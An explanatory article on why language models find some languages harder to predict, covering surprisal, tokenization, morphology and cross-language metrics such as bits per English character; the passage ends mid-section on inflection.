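# Why some languages are harder for neural language models to predict

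## What it means for a language to be hard to predict

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. The same design works for any written language, but when researchers train identical models on the same content in different languages, the models predict some languages better than others. Proposed explanations include how a language builds its words, how many distinct words its texts contain, how software splits those texts into units, and how much text is available for training.

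Here, difficulty means the number of bits a given model needs to encode a given text, and a different model may need a different number for the same text. It does not measure how long a person needs to learn a language such as Finnish or Turkish.

### From probabilities to bits

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook on language processing, illustrate prediction with the phrase "so long and thanks for". Their imagined model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word and "the" a probability of 0.33, and leaves the rest to less likely words. To get the probability of a whole sentence, one multiplies such numbers together, each taken in the context of everything before it. This is the chain rule of probability:

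P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

*N-gram Language Models*, a later chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives an example using a very simple model built from questions that people typed or spoke to a restaurant guide for Berkeley, California. The model predicts each word from only the one before it, so in "I want English food" the probability of "food" depends only on "English". The middle column below shows the model's probabilities for this sentence, and the right-hand column converts each one into surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, −log₂ p.

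| Next unit | Probability | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| want | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| English | 0.0011 | 9.8 |
| food | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| (end of sentence) | 0.68 | 0.6 |
| Whole sentence | 0.000031 | 15.0 |

Each halving of the probability adds one bit of surprisal. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, a sentence's surprisal is the sum of the surprisals of its units. About two thirds of the total comes from one word, "English", which rarely followed "want" in the guide's records. "Chinese" followed it more often, with a probability of 0.0065, and would have added 7.3 bits. Surprisal therefore depends on the training text as well as on the sentence.

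The 15 bits can be understood more concretely as storage space. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019) point out in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* that a sentence's surprisal is the number of bits needed to store it under a compression scheme derived from the model. The scheme gives probable sentences short codes and improbable ones long codes. On this view, a language is hard for a model if the model compresses it badly.

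Most papers on language models instead report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal per unit in bits. The sentence above has five units, counting the end marker, so the average is 15.0 / 5 = 3.0 bits and the perplexity is 2³ = 8. This means the model was roughly as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations.

Perplexity depends on how a model divides text into units, which makes it hard to compare across languages. Suppose a second model cuts the same sentence into ten smaller units and gives the whole sentence the same probability. The total is still 15 bits, but the average falls to 1.5 and the perplexity to about 2.8, even though the second model predicts the sentence no better. Jurafsky and Martin therefore restrict perplexity comparisons to models with identical vocabularies, which models of two different languages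 hardly ever have. Total bits do not have this problem, but they mean little across languages unless the texts have the same content, so the comparisons use parallel text, the same material in several languages.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

A model that looks one word back misses most of what makes language predictable. The studies that first raised the question of difficulty across languages relied mainly on recurrent neural networks, which process a text one unit at a time and carry a running summary of what came before. The summary is a list of numbers known as the hidden state. At each step the network computes a new one from the old:

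hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ)

Here xₜ is a list of numbers that represents the current unit, hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, U and W are weights the network learns in training, and g is a fixed non-linear function. A final layer turns hₜ into a probability for every possible next unit. In principle, the hidden state can hold information from the beginning of the text.

In practice, simple recurrent networks lose distant information. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, give the example "The flights the airline was canceling were full". It is easy to predict "was" right after "airline", but "were" is much harder because its plural subject, "flights", is several words back and the singular noun "airline" comes in between. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with an extra store of context and a set of gates, which are small learned filters. One gate deletes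 information that later predictions no longer need, and another adds information that they will probably need. Most of the early cross-language comparisons used LSTMs as their recurrent models.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, describe the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer processes all the units of a passage in parallel, and its attention layers let the prediction at each position draw directly on any earlier position, rather than on a single running summary of the preceding text.

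### Words, characters and subwords

The examples so far used words as units, but a model can just as well predict letters or pieces of words, called subwords. The sentence below comes from Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues, who show it split into subwords.

| Unit | The sentence as the model processes it | Number of units |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The · exoskeleton · is · generally · blue | 5 |
| Subwords | The · ex · os · kel · eton · is · gener · ally · blue | 9 |
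| Characters | T h e ␣ e x o s k e l e t o n ␣ i s ␣ g e n e r a l l y ␣ b l u e | 33 |

Words are a problematic unit of prediction, though they seem the natural choice to English speakers. Some languages do not mark word boundaries in writing, so the number of words in a sentence can be disputed. *Words and Tokens* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a seven-character Chinese sentence meaning "Yao Ming reaches the finals", which one annotation standard divides into three words and another into five. New words also keep appearing as a text gets longer. Under Heaps' law, an empirical regularity, the number of distinct words in a text grows a little faster than the square root of its length, so even an enormous training text will lack some words that turn up later.

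Characters solve both problems, but they make sequences very long, and the model has to assemble every word letter by letter. Subwords are the usual compromise, and byte-pair encoding (BPE) is the best-known way to find them. BPE began as a data compression method, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words for translation systems.

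BPE is simple enough to do by hand on an invented corpus of nine words: "cat" three times, "cats" twice, "hat" three times and "hats" once. It starts from single letters and counts how often each pair of adjacent letters occurs within the words.

1. The pair a + t occurs nine times, more than c + a (five), h + a (four) or t + s (three). BPE merges it everywhere into a new unit, "at".
2. Now c + at occurs five times, h + at four times and at + s three times. The next new unit is "cat".
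3. That leaves h + at in front with four occurrences, and BPE creates "hat".

The tokenizer vocabulary, the fixed set of units from which the model predicts, now has eight entries: the five original letters and the three merged units. "Cats" is now split into cat · s, and "hats" into hat · s. To tokenize a new word, the software splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Chats", which never occurred in the corpus, becomes c · hat · s.

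The result separates the plural "s", as a linguist would, but it also splits "chat" into "c" and "hat", which has no basis in meaning, because BPE merges units only by frequency. A fourth merge would join "cat" and "s", which occur together twice, and leave the rarer "hats" in two pieces, so the plural ending would be a separate unit in "hats" but not in "cats". Researchers can choose any number of merges, from none, which leaves single characters, to enough to make every word in the training text a single unit. Systems in use today have vocabularies of roughly 50,000 to 200,000 units.

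For comparing languages, the most important feature of subword and character models is that they can spell out any word. Older word models had a fixed list of words and replaced every word outside it with a single "unknown" symbol, usually written UNK. In *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018) call the choice of the list "something of a black art". Some researchers kept the 10,000 most common words, while others kept every word that occurred at least twice. Replacing more words with UNK improves perplexity but makes the model less useful.

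Replacing every word outside a fixed list with a single symbol makes rare words look easier to predict than they are. If one word in sixteen is off the list, a model can give the symbol a probability of 1/16 wherever a word is due, and every rare word then takes four bits, whether it is "exoskeleton" or a surname of twenty letters. Spelling the word out would usually take far more. A language with many more rare word forms than another has more of its text replaced by the symbol, so its measured difficulty drops exactly where it is hard to predict. *Between words and characters* (Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2021), a history of tokenization methods, adds that removing rare words is not feasible in languages with rich word structure and many distinct forms.

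A fair comparison therefore needs open-vocabulary models, which must predict every character of the text. Stray characters from foreign scripts still get a stand-in symbol, but they are too rare to affect the totals. A subword model could also produce "chats" in several ways, for instance as c · h · at · s, and strictly speaking the word's probability is the sum over all of them. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues score only the segmentation that BPE outputs, so their surprisals are, if anything, a little too high.

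### How languages build words

English nouns have two forms, such as "book" and "books", while Cotterell and colleagues count at least twelve for Turkish nouns. *Kitap* is "book", *kitaplar* is "books", and *kitabı* is "the book" when it is the object of a verb. Other endings express "to the book", "in the book" or "from the book", each in the singular and the plural. Possessive endings multiply the forms further. For example, *kitaplarımda* means "in my books". An English text repeats "book" next to various small words, while a Turkish text spreads the same mentions over many forms, so each form is rarer.

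A morpheme is the smallest meaningful piece of a word. "Books" has two, "book" and "-s". Inflection uses morphemes to mark grammatical information like number, case or tense, producing another form of the same word. Compounding joins two or more words into a new one, as in "bookcase". German does this freely and writes the result without spaces, as in *Abwasserbehandlungsanlage* ("sewage treatment plant"). English builds the same compound but keeps the spaces, so part of the difference between the two languages is spelling.

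Languages differ in how many morphemes their words contain. In isolating languages, such as Vietnamese and Cantonese, the average is barely above one. In polysynthetic languages, at the other extreme, a single word can express what would otherwise take a sentence. Jurafsky and Martin cite a verb in Koryak, a language of the Kamchatka peninsula, that contains morphemes for "midnight", "big", "yurt cover" and "sew", and a marker for "I". They also reproduce early counts by the linguist Joseph Greenberg, who found 1.1 morphemes per word in Vietnamese, 1.7 in English, 2.1 in Old English, 2.5 in Swahili and 3.7 in Greenlandic.

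Languages also differ in how easily their words can be divided into meaningful parts. In agglutinative languages, each ending tends to carry one grammatical feature and have a visible boundary. The Turkish *kitap-lar-ım-da*, "in my books", divides into book, plural, my and in. In fusional languages, one ending tends to carry several features. In the Russian *stolom*, "by means of a table", the ending *-om* marks the instrumental case, the singular and the noun's declension class, and it can't be divided into a separate part for each.

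These labels describe tendencies. English is often close to isolating, yet the "-s" of "she reads" is fusional because it marks third person, singular and present tense together. The boundaries within Turkish words are not perfectly clean either. The *p* of *kitap* becomes *b* in *kitabı*, so a program that matches strings of letters will not find *kitap* inside *kitabı*. In *Morphology Matters*, Park, Steimel and colleagues (2020) caution that sorting languages into a handful of types is not always clear-cut. Greenberg's figures form a scale without obvious gaps, so any cutoff between types is partly a convention.

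### Two readings of a high bit count

Cotterell and colleagues give two possible reasons a model might need more bits for a Turkish text than for its English counterpart. The Turkish text may contain more unpredictable information, because its extra morphemes express things that the rest of the text does not. Or the extra morphemes may be predictable in principle, but the model fails to predict them.

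Information theory makes the division exact. Over a long text, the average surprisal is the sum of two terms:

average surprisal = H + D

H is the entropy of the language, the average number of bits that even a perfect model would need. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of extra bits a model needs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. D is zero for a perfect model and positive for any other. The first explanation is about H and the second is about D, but an experiment measures only their sum.

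Two invented languages show how one term can be mistaken for another. In both, every verb takes one of two endings. In the first language, the ending marks whether the speaker saw the event or only heard about it. Some real languages require this distinction, including Turkish, where *geldi* means "came" and *gelmiş* means "came, apparently". If both endings are equally common and nothing earlier in the text hints at which one will appear, even a perfect model needs one bit for each ending. In the second language, the ending marks whether the subject is singular or plural, which the subject has already shown, so a perfect model would need no bits for it. A model that has not learned this connection gives each ending a probability of one half, so its measured surprisal is one bit, the same as in the first language.

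Cotterell and colleagues divide the second explanation further, according to what the model misses. It may miss the morphemes themselves because its units are whole words or single characters, and morphemes fall between the two in size. BPE does not always solve this problem. In a Turkish Bible verse printed by Park and colleagues, BPE keeps *kılıçla*, "with the sword", as one unit, although it consists of *kılıç*, "sword", and *-la*, "with". A model with such units does not automatically apply what it has learned from *kılıç* to *kılıçla*.

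Alternatively, the model may have the right units but miss the context that determines which one comes next. Examples are the "were" in the sentence about canceled flights and a Turkish object ending, which a reader can often predict from the sentence's meaning or word order. The remedy would be a model that makes better use of the preceding text, since better units would not help much.

A better model lowers D but doesn't change H, so if the gap between two languages narrows as models improve, that supports the second of the two explanations. A gap that persists is harder to interpret, because nobody knows the true entropy of Turkish or English, or therefore how much models can still improve. Cotterell and colleagues left the question open. A year later, Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues wrote that they suspected imperfect models caused much of the difference, but conceded that extra bits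 could be interpreted as extra information only if the model were perfect.

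## How to compare difficulty fairly across languages

A model's total surprisal on a parallel text grows with the text's length, so researchers usually divide it by that length before reporting it. The unit used to measure length can change which language appears harder.

### Bits per character, per byte and per English character

Open-vocabulary models are usually compared by bits per character, which is the surprisal of a text divided by its number of characters. This works well within one language, because two models with different tokenizers still divide by the same number. Between languages, the divisor depends on spelling. Cotterell and colleagues give the example of the word for an attempted coup, *puč* in Czech and *Putsch* in German. Both words end in the same sound, but Czech writes it with one letter and German with four. If a Czech model and a German model each assign the word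 a surprisal of 12 bits, the result is 12 / 3 = 4 bits per character for Czech and 12 / 6 = 2 for German. German looks twice as easy, although the models predict the word equally well.

Writing both languages in phonetic symbols would not make the comparison much fairer. Many languages have sounds that are determined by neighboring sounds, and each of these lengthens the text while adding almost no bits, which lowers the average bits per symbol.

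Bits per byte has a similar flaw, because some scripts need more bytes, the units in which computers store text, for each character. Under UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026, *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*). An Arabic text with the same surprisal and the same number of characters as an English one would therefore have about half as many bits per byte.

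Cotterell and colleagues repaired this by using one divisor for all languages:

bits per English character = surprisal of the sentence / number of characters in its English counterpart

The English word "putsch" has six letters, so *puč* and *Putsch* both get 12 / 6 = 2 bits per English character. Dividing by French characters instead would multiply every language's figure by the same constant, so the languages would still be ordered by total bits. The division only makes the numbers easier to read.

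The table shows both measures for seven of the study's 21 languages. The figures come from LSTMs trained on European Parliament speeches.

| Language | Characters of text (millions) | Bits per character | Bits per English character |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Portuguese | 4.8 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| French | 4.9 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Estonian | 3.9 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| German | 4.8 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
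| Finnish | 4.2 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Hungarian | 4.3 | 1.04 | 1.09 |

French and Portuguese look easier than English when measured in bits per character, because they spread the same content over more letters. Bits per English character removes this effect by dividing each language's total bits by the number of characters in the English version. On this measure, English is the easiest of the 21 languages, though Danish ties with it when rounded to two decimals. French needs 8% more bits than English, and Hungarian needs 28% more. Estonian moves ahead of German in the ranking.

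*Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (2026) still uses this measure to compare models of languages with different word orders. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, apply it to European Parliament speeches to find which parties' texts models predict worst. They report that in monolingual collections of political texts, bits per character fell as texts got longer, because a long text gives the model more context for each prediction. They therefore compared only sets of texts with similar lengths.

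### A difficulty coefficient for each language

Total surprisals are comparable only if every language has every sentence. If one translation lacks a long paragraph, its total drops and the language looks easier. To handle missing sentences, Mielke and colleagues replaced the totals with a regression, a formula they fitted to the surprisals of all the sentences in all the languages at once.

The formula starts from the idea that all translations of sentence i express the same content, which has some size nᵢ in abstract units of information. If language j always spent the same number of bits on each unit, the surprisal yᵢⱼ of the sentence in that language would be nᵢ times a constant for the language. They write this constant as exp(dⱼ), which keeps it positive, and call dⱼ the difficulty of the language. Real translations scatter around this value, so a third factor stands for noise:

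yᵢⱼ = nᵢ · exp(dⱼ) · exp(εᵢⱼ)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln yᵢⱼ = ln nᵢ + dⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Each sentence has a size nᵢ, each language has a difficulty dⱼ, and the noise εᵢⱼ is normally distributed around zero. Fitting the model means finding the sizes and difficulties that make the observed surprisals most probable. In this basic version, only differences between the difficulties are meaningful, because doubling every nᵢ and halving every exp(dⱼ) would give the same predictions. A difference of 0.10 means one language needs exp(0.10) ≈ 1.105 times as many bits as the other, or about 10% more. For small differences, multiplying the difference by 100 gives roughly the percentage.

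An invented example shows what the regression adds. Four sentences were to be translated into three languages, but the English translator skipped the hard one, the Bulgarian translator the easy one, and the German translator one of the other two. The entries are in bits.

| Sentence | English | German | Bulgarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | 22 | 24 | missing |
| 2 | 55 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 (hard) | missing | 120 | 100 |
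| 4 | 44 | missing | 40 |
| Average of what exists | 40.3 | 68.0 | 63.3 |

English needs 10% more bits than Bulgarian on sentences 2 and 4, the only ones that exist in both languages, even though its average is 36% lower.

The regression estimates sizes of 20, 50, 100 and 40 for the four sentences. With Bulgarian's difficulty set to 0, English has a difficulty of ln 1.1 = 0.095 and German ln 1.2 = 0.182. These values reproduce every entry in the table exactly. For example, they give 100 × 1.2 = 120 bits for the hard sentence in German. They also imply values for the missing entries, 110 bits for the hard sentence in English and 20 for the easy one in Bulgarian. With these entries filled in, the averages are 57.8 bits for English and 52.5 for Bulgarian, so English is again 10% harder.

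Comparing English and Bulgarian only on the sentences they share would have given the same answer. But the regression also works when two languages have no sentences in common. We can compare English with German on sentence 1 and German with Bulgarian on sentence 3, and combining the two ratios through German again gives 1.1.

The method assumes that sentences are missing completely at random, but translators are more likely to skip sentences that are difficult or seem useless. Mielke and colleagues therefore used complete parallel text wherever they could, and relied on the method's ability to handle gaps only when comparing translated with original text. The regression also does not correct for gaps in the training data, so the language models must still learn from the same content in every language. Otherwise, a difference between them could come from their training data.

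### Noise in long sentences and in bad translations

The basic formula gives every sentence the same relative noise, so a sentence with 20 units of content is as likely to need 30% more bits than expected as a sentence with 10 units. This is implausible because a longer sentence involves more small decisions by the translator, and some that add bits will be offset by others that save bits. Relative noise should therefore tend to be smaller in longer sentences.

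The second version of the regression treats a sentence of size nᵢ as nᵢ independent choices, each with its own random factor. The sum of these factors has no simple distribution, so Mielke and colleagues approximate it with a single one whose variance depends on the size of the sentence:

σᵢ² = ln(1 + (exp(σ²) − 1) / nᵢ)

Here σ describes the noise in one unit of content. If σ is 0.5, the formula gives σᵢ = 0.167 for a sentence of 10 units and 0.084 for one of 40, so a sentence with four times the content has about half the relative noise. Long sentences therefore count for more in the estimate of a language's difficulty.

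Careless translations cause a different problem. If a translator leaves out half of a paragraph, its surprisal will be far too low for reasons unrelated to the language. Such a large deviation is almost impossible under a normal distribution, so fitting shifts the language's coefficient to accommodate it. The third version replaces the normal distribution with a Laplace distribution, which gives extreme values a higher probability, so an occasional one has less influence on d.

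Mielke and colleagues compared the three versions by how well they predicted the surprisals of sentences left out of the fitting. On the parliamentary speeches, the version with shrinking noise did best. On the Bibles, all three did about equally well, and the outlier-resistant version gave more consistent results across subsets of the data than the one with shrinking noise. They used the version with shrinking noise for all the coefficients below because it was simpler and faster to fit.

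### Parliamentary debates and Bible verses

The Europarl corpus contains decades of European Parliament debates in up to 21 languages. Mielke and colleagues used a corrected edition that divides the debates into speakers' turns and aligns the paragraphs within them. They first discarded every turn in which the languages had unequal numbers of paragraphs, a clear sign of misalignment. This removed about 27% of the material. Only 14% of the remaining paragraphs existed in all 21 languages. They kept these 78,169 paragraphs, which contain about 6.4 million words in English. From every block of 30 paragraphs, they used 20 for training, five for tuning the models and five for the final test, so all three sets draw on the same sessions.

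Europarl is large, but all its languages are European, and all except Finnish, Hungarian and Estonian are Indo-European. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights exists in more than 500 languages but is much too short to train a model. The Bible is between the two in size. Thomas Mayer and Michael Cysouw assembled a collection of 1,174 Bibles with numbered verses, most of which contain little more than the New Testament. Using the New Testament alone would have given a wider range of languages, but it has fewer than 8,000 verses.

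No verse appears in all of these Bibles, and no single Bible contains every verse found in the others, so each additional Bible can shrink the set of verses that all the chosen Bibles share. Mielke and colleagues chose the Bibles that maximized the number of Bibles times the number of shared verses, with at least 20,000 verses in total. Under this rule, three Bibles that share ten verses (a score of 30) would beat five that share five (25). The researchers wrote the choice as an integer linear program, an optimization problem made up here of yes-or-no decisions about each Bible and each verse, and standard software found the exact optimum in a few hours.

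The result was 25,996 verses in each of 106 Bibles, or about 2.8 million verses. The Bibles cover 62 languages from 13 families, including Mayan and Quechuan languages and two constructed ones, Esperanto and Klingon. The sample is still lopsided, with 22 Indo-European languages and only one or two from several other families. Each Bible has about 700,000 words, roughly a ninth of the English side of Europarl. Fourteen of the languages are also in Europarl, so the two corpora together cover 69 languages.

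### How large the differences are

On the Bibles, the standard deviation of d was 0.076 for models that predict BPE units and 0.063 for models that predict characters. A language one standard deviation harder than another therefore needs about 8% more bits with BPE and 6.5% more with characters. The BPE coefficients range from roughly −0.15 to 0.25, so the hardest Bible needs about 50% more bits than the easiest. On Europarl, the coefficients span only about 0.09 with BPE and 0.18 with characters, so the hardest language needs about 9% more bits than the easiest with BPE and 20% more with characters.

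German and Hungarian were the hardest languages in both corpora, and English and Lithuanian were the easiest. Most languages changed rank between the character models and the BPE models, but German ranked hardest with both. These results don't fit a simple idea of which languages are complicated, since Lithuanian has a rich system of noun and verb endings, while German has a fairly modest one by European standards.

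These coefficients are for particular translations, though, and several languages had more than one. Mielke and colleagues estimated a separate d for each Bible, so the spread among Bibles in the same language shows how much d depends on the translator. They made the same check on a second collection, from machine translation competitions, in which every sentence has four English translations.

| Texts compared | Standard deviation of d, BPE | Standard deviation of d, characters |
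|---|---|---|
| All 106 Bibles | 0.076 | 0.063 |
| 11 German Bibles | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 11 French Bibles | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 4 English Bibles | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4 English translations from the competitions | 0.01 | 0.03 |

They conclude that style accounts for less than half the variance. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so for BPE and German Bibles the share is 0.05² / 0.076², or about 43%, which is hardly negligible. Most of the 62 languages had only one Bible. If two such languages were equally hard and style effects had a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between their coefficients would have a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2 = 0.07, nearly as large as the spread among all the Bibles. A gap of a few percent between two languages with one Bible each may therefore come from the translators' style, so the order of neighboring languages on the list means little.

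Bible translations differ in age and purpose, and some are deliberately archaic. The competition translators, by contrast, produced four English versions that scored within about 1% of one another under BPE. If English is typical in this respect, modern translations of ordinary prose should give steadier coefficients than scripture.

### Translated and original text

Most of the text in a parallel corpus is translated, and linguists have long held that translated language, or translationese, is simpler than what people write or say in their own language. Cotterell and colleagues named this as a weakness of their study. Many of the original speeches were in English, so simplified text may have made the other languages easier to predict, but English was still the easiest.

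Mielke and colleagues could test the idea directly because Europarl often records which language a speaker used. They split each language in two, for example into original German and German translated from other languages, and estimated a coefficient for each half. No sentence can be in both halves of the same language, so they couldn't simply compare totals and needed a regression that handles the missing sentences. The regression also separates the effect of the language from the effect of the subject. If German speakers like to talk about complicated things, the translations of their speeches need more bits too, so the content sizes nᵢ account for the effect.

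In the eight languages with at least 500 original paragraphs in the test data, original text at first seemed harder to predict than translated text. Its d was 0.027 higher (± 0.023), equal to about 2.7% more bits. However, the models had trained mostly on translations, so they may have predicted translated text better only because it was more like their training data.

To check this, Mielke and colleagues trained new models on equal amounts of original and translated text. All models had to learn from the same content, and a speech is original in only one language, so they could balance only one language at a time. They repeated this for ten languages, each time with about a million words on the English side. The difference almost disappeared, at −0.0044 (± 0.022).

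The two ranges overlap, so the experiments do not show that balancing the training text removed a real gap. An effect of a percent or two could still exist, but it would be small compared with the differences between languages. The result applies only to prediction by a model trained on a single language, so translated text may still be easier for a person to read.

### Equal meaning and equal information

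All these comparisons assume that a sentence and its translation give their respective models roughly the same prediction task. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, questioned this with a hypothetical example. A Spanish model has a perplexity of 20 on *Sabe jugar al ajedrez*, while an English model has a perplexity of 22 on "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 on "Can you play chess". Both English sentences are valid translations, so which language looks easier depends on which one is in the test set.

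The objection rests on two senses of "information". In everyday use, the two English questions carry the same information because they mean the same thing. In information theory, the information in a sentence is its surprisal, which depends on the exact words. A parallel text keeps information in the everyday sense roughly constant across languages, but surprisal can still vary.

Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) tested the objection in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*. They trained small transformers on Europarl and evaluated them on 1,997 English news sentences, each with four German versions: two independent translations and a paraphrase of each, written to change the wording as much as possible. They called a sentence consistent if all four German versions scored better than the English one or all four scored worse. If the English score fell between the German ones,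 the result of the comparison depended on which German version was used.

With a separate model for each language, 47% of sentences were inconsistent by average surprisal per token and 50% by bits per character. A single model trained on all the languages did no better, at 51% and 52%. If language made no difference, the English sentence would be like a fifth version from the same pool, and it would fall between the others 60% of the time. For single sentences, wording matters about as much as language.

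Averages over the whole test set varied much less. The four German versions had between 2.09 and 2.20 bits per character and English had 2.27, so German was easier in all four. Poelman and de Lhoneux then sorted the four German versions of each sentence by score and built new test sets from them, one with the lowest-scoring version of every sentence and one with the highest. These averaged 1.82 and 2.44 bits per character, on either side of English. Average surprisal per token showed the same pattern. English had 6.91, the original German sets ranged from 6.43 to 6.64, and the sorted sets ranged from 5.89 to 7.23. German would therefore seem easier than English on the lowest-scoring set and harder on the highest-scoring one.

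The sorted sets show how much wording alone could change a result, but no ordinary corpus looks like them. To produce one, a translator would have to choose the most predictable of several phrasings almost 2,000 times in a row, as judged by a model they had never seen. The ranking stayed the same in the sets that people wrote.

A more serious limitation is that Poelman and de Lhoneux never tested total surprisal per sentence, which the earlier comparisons used. Their "negative log-likelihood" is an average per token, so it has the same weakness as perplexity. They also define bits per English character as a language's own bits per character divided by the English figure, which brings back the spelling problem. By that definition, Chinese appears more than three times as hard as English, though they offer this reading only to illustrate how the numbers would appear. The original definition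 does not depend on the number of Chinese characters.

Their theoretical point still holds despite these limits. Parallel text doesn't guarantee equal information, and a ranking of languages needs some evidence that it would hold for other translations. The objection doesn't apply to comparisons between two models with the same test text and tokenizer, which Poelman and de Lhoneux accept as fair.

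### Six metrics on fifty models

*Apples to Apples?* (August 2026), a direct reply, compares six metrics on 50 monolingual versions of the transformer GPT-2, five for each of ten languages. The languages include Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Turkish as well as European ones. All the models were trained on the same parallel text, mostly film subtitles, with about 20 million words per language. The five models for each language differ only in tokenizer vocabulary size, which ranges from 8,192 to 81,920 units.

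Five of the metrics are bits per character, bits per byte, perplexity, average surprisal per token and mean reciprocal rank. Mean reciprocal rank uses only the correct next token's rank among the model's guesses, not its probability. First place scores 1, second 1/2, third 1/3, and so on. The sixth metric is sentence-level surprisal, the sum of surprisal over a sentence, which ranks languages in the same order as bits per English character.

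If a metric reflects how well a model has learned a language, you should not be able to predict its rankings from text length alone. *Apples to Apples?* checks this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated. These are the results for FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 sentences professionally translated into more than 200 languages.

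| Metric | Length of the text in | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per character | characters | −0.81 |
| Bits per byte | bytes | −0.94 |
| Perplexity | tokens | −0.93 |
| Surprisal per token | tokens | −0.93 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | tokens | 0.89 |
| Sentence-level surprisal | characters | −0.38 |
| Sentence-level surprisal | bytes | 0.14 |
| Sentence-level surprisal | tokens | −0.19 |

For the first five metrics, a text scores better the longer it is in the relevant unit. Chinese ranked last in bits per character and bits per byte because its writing is so compact. Perplexity ranked the models mostly by vocabulary size, regardless of language, because a smaller vocabulary splits the text into more tokens that are each easier to predict. These results count against Shani and colleagues' recommendation to compare languages using metrics based on characters or morphemes. Bits per character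 is still suitable for comparing tokenizers within one language.

None of the three correlations for sentence-level surprisal is statistically significant, but with only ten languages, this is limited evidence that no relationship exists. A rank correlation across ten languages has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the −0.38 with the number of characters could still reflect a moderate relationship. Even so, the contrast with the other five metrics is large enough to hold.

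Perplexity can fail badly in an extreme case like the original GPT-2, which was trained almost entirely on English. *Apples to Apples?* runs the model on FLORES-200 in four languages and also tests whether it chooses grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones, where guessing would score 0.50.

| Language | Perplexity | Surprisal per sentence in bits | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.8 | 143 | 0.97 |
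| Chinese | 32.8 | 401 | 0.54 |
| Russian | 9.5 | 359 | 0.43 |
| Arabic | 12.2 | 362 | 0.50 |

GPT-2 has its lowest perplexity in Russian, even though it does worse than guessing on the Russian grammar test. Its tokenizer has few units for Cyrillic script, so it cuts an average Russian sentence into about 110 pieces, compared with about 25 for the English one. Many of these pieces are fragments of letters, which are easy to predict from the previous fragment, and this lowers the average surprisal per piece. The total surprisal is still two and a half times that of English.

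*Apples to Apples?* then repeats the German experiment with the two independent translations and without the paraphrases. It also builds the two sorted sets, one from the lower-scoring translation of each sentence and one from the higher-scoring translation. By sentence-level surprisal, English was easier than all four German sets. By perplexity, surprisal per token and mean reciprocal rank, the ranking of the two languages depended on the translation, especially with larger vocabularies. Bits per character and bits per byte were also consistent across the sets but ranked the languages in the opposite order, so consistency alone can't show that a metric is right. In random samples of sentences, drawn 15 times for each sample size, rankings were unstable with 100 sentences or fewer and settled at around 500.

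Leaving out the paraphrases made the test easier, and *Apples to Apples?* concedes that the lowest German set might have dropped below English with them included. It defends the choice by arguing that paraphrases often differ in meaning. "Can you play chess" may be about whether there is a board in the house, while "Do you know how to play chess" is only about knowledge of the game. Translators have to stay closer to the source than writers told to change as much as possible. This defense is reasonable, but in making it the paper accepts the main premise of the objection, that sentences with the same gist can carry different amounts of information. The remaining disagreement is about how much translations vary, which *Apples to Apples?* measures for only one pair of languages.

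The Bible results suggest that a large sample doesn't fully solve the problem. Averaging over 500 sentences removes chance differences in wording between sentences, but a translator's general style affects every sentence in the same direction. Each Bible in the study by Mielke and colleagues had more than 4,000 test verses, and the German ones still differed from one another by about 5%. Adding translators would reduce that difference, but adding sentences from the same translator would not.

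Rankings by sentence-level surprisal also varied more across test sets than rankings by the other metrics. *Apples to Apples?* counts this as a strength, arguing that the other metrics give stable rankings only because text length largely determines them. That explanation fits the correlations, but the variation also means that a ranking from subtitles or scripture may not carry over to news. Even a ranking that did carry over would reflect both the information in the text and the shortcomings of the model, because a bit count always combines the two. *Apples to Apples?* accepts this and defends sentence-level surprisal only as the least biased of the common metrics.

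## Inflectional morphology as the cause

Cotterell and colleagues first considered inflection as the cause of gaps like the one between English and Hungarian. English words have few inflected forms, while Hungarian and Finnish words have many.

### How endings could add bits

One way inflection could make a text harder to predict is by making each word form rarer. Suppose a noun occurs 120 times in the training text. If it has two forms, used equally often, each appears 60 times. If it has twelve, each appears ten times, and because real usage is uneven, the rarest may never appear. A model that treats every form as a separate word has to learn each one from those few examples. A character model can learn that the forms begin with the same letters, so rarity should be less of a problem for it.

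The other is choice. Under the chain rule, the surprisal of an inflected word is the surprisal of its dictionary form, or lemma, plus the surprisal of its ending:

−log₂ P(form) = −log₂ P(lemma) − log₂ P(ending | lemma)

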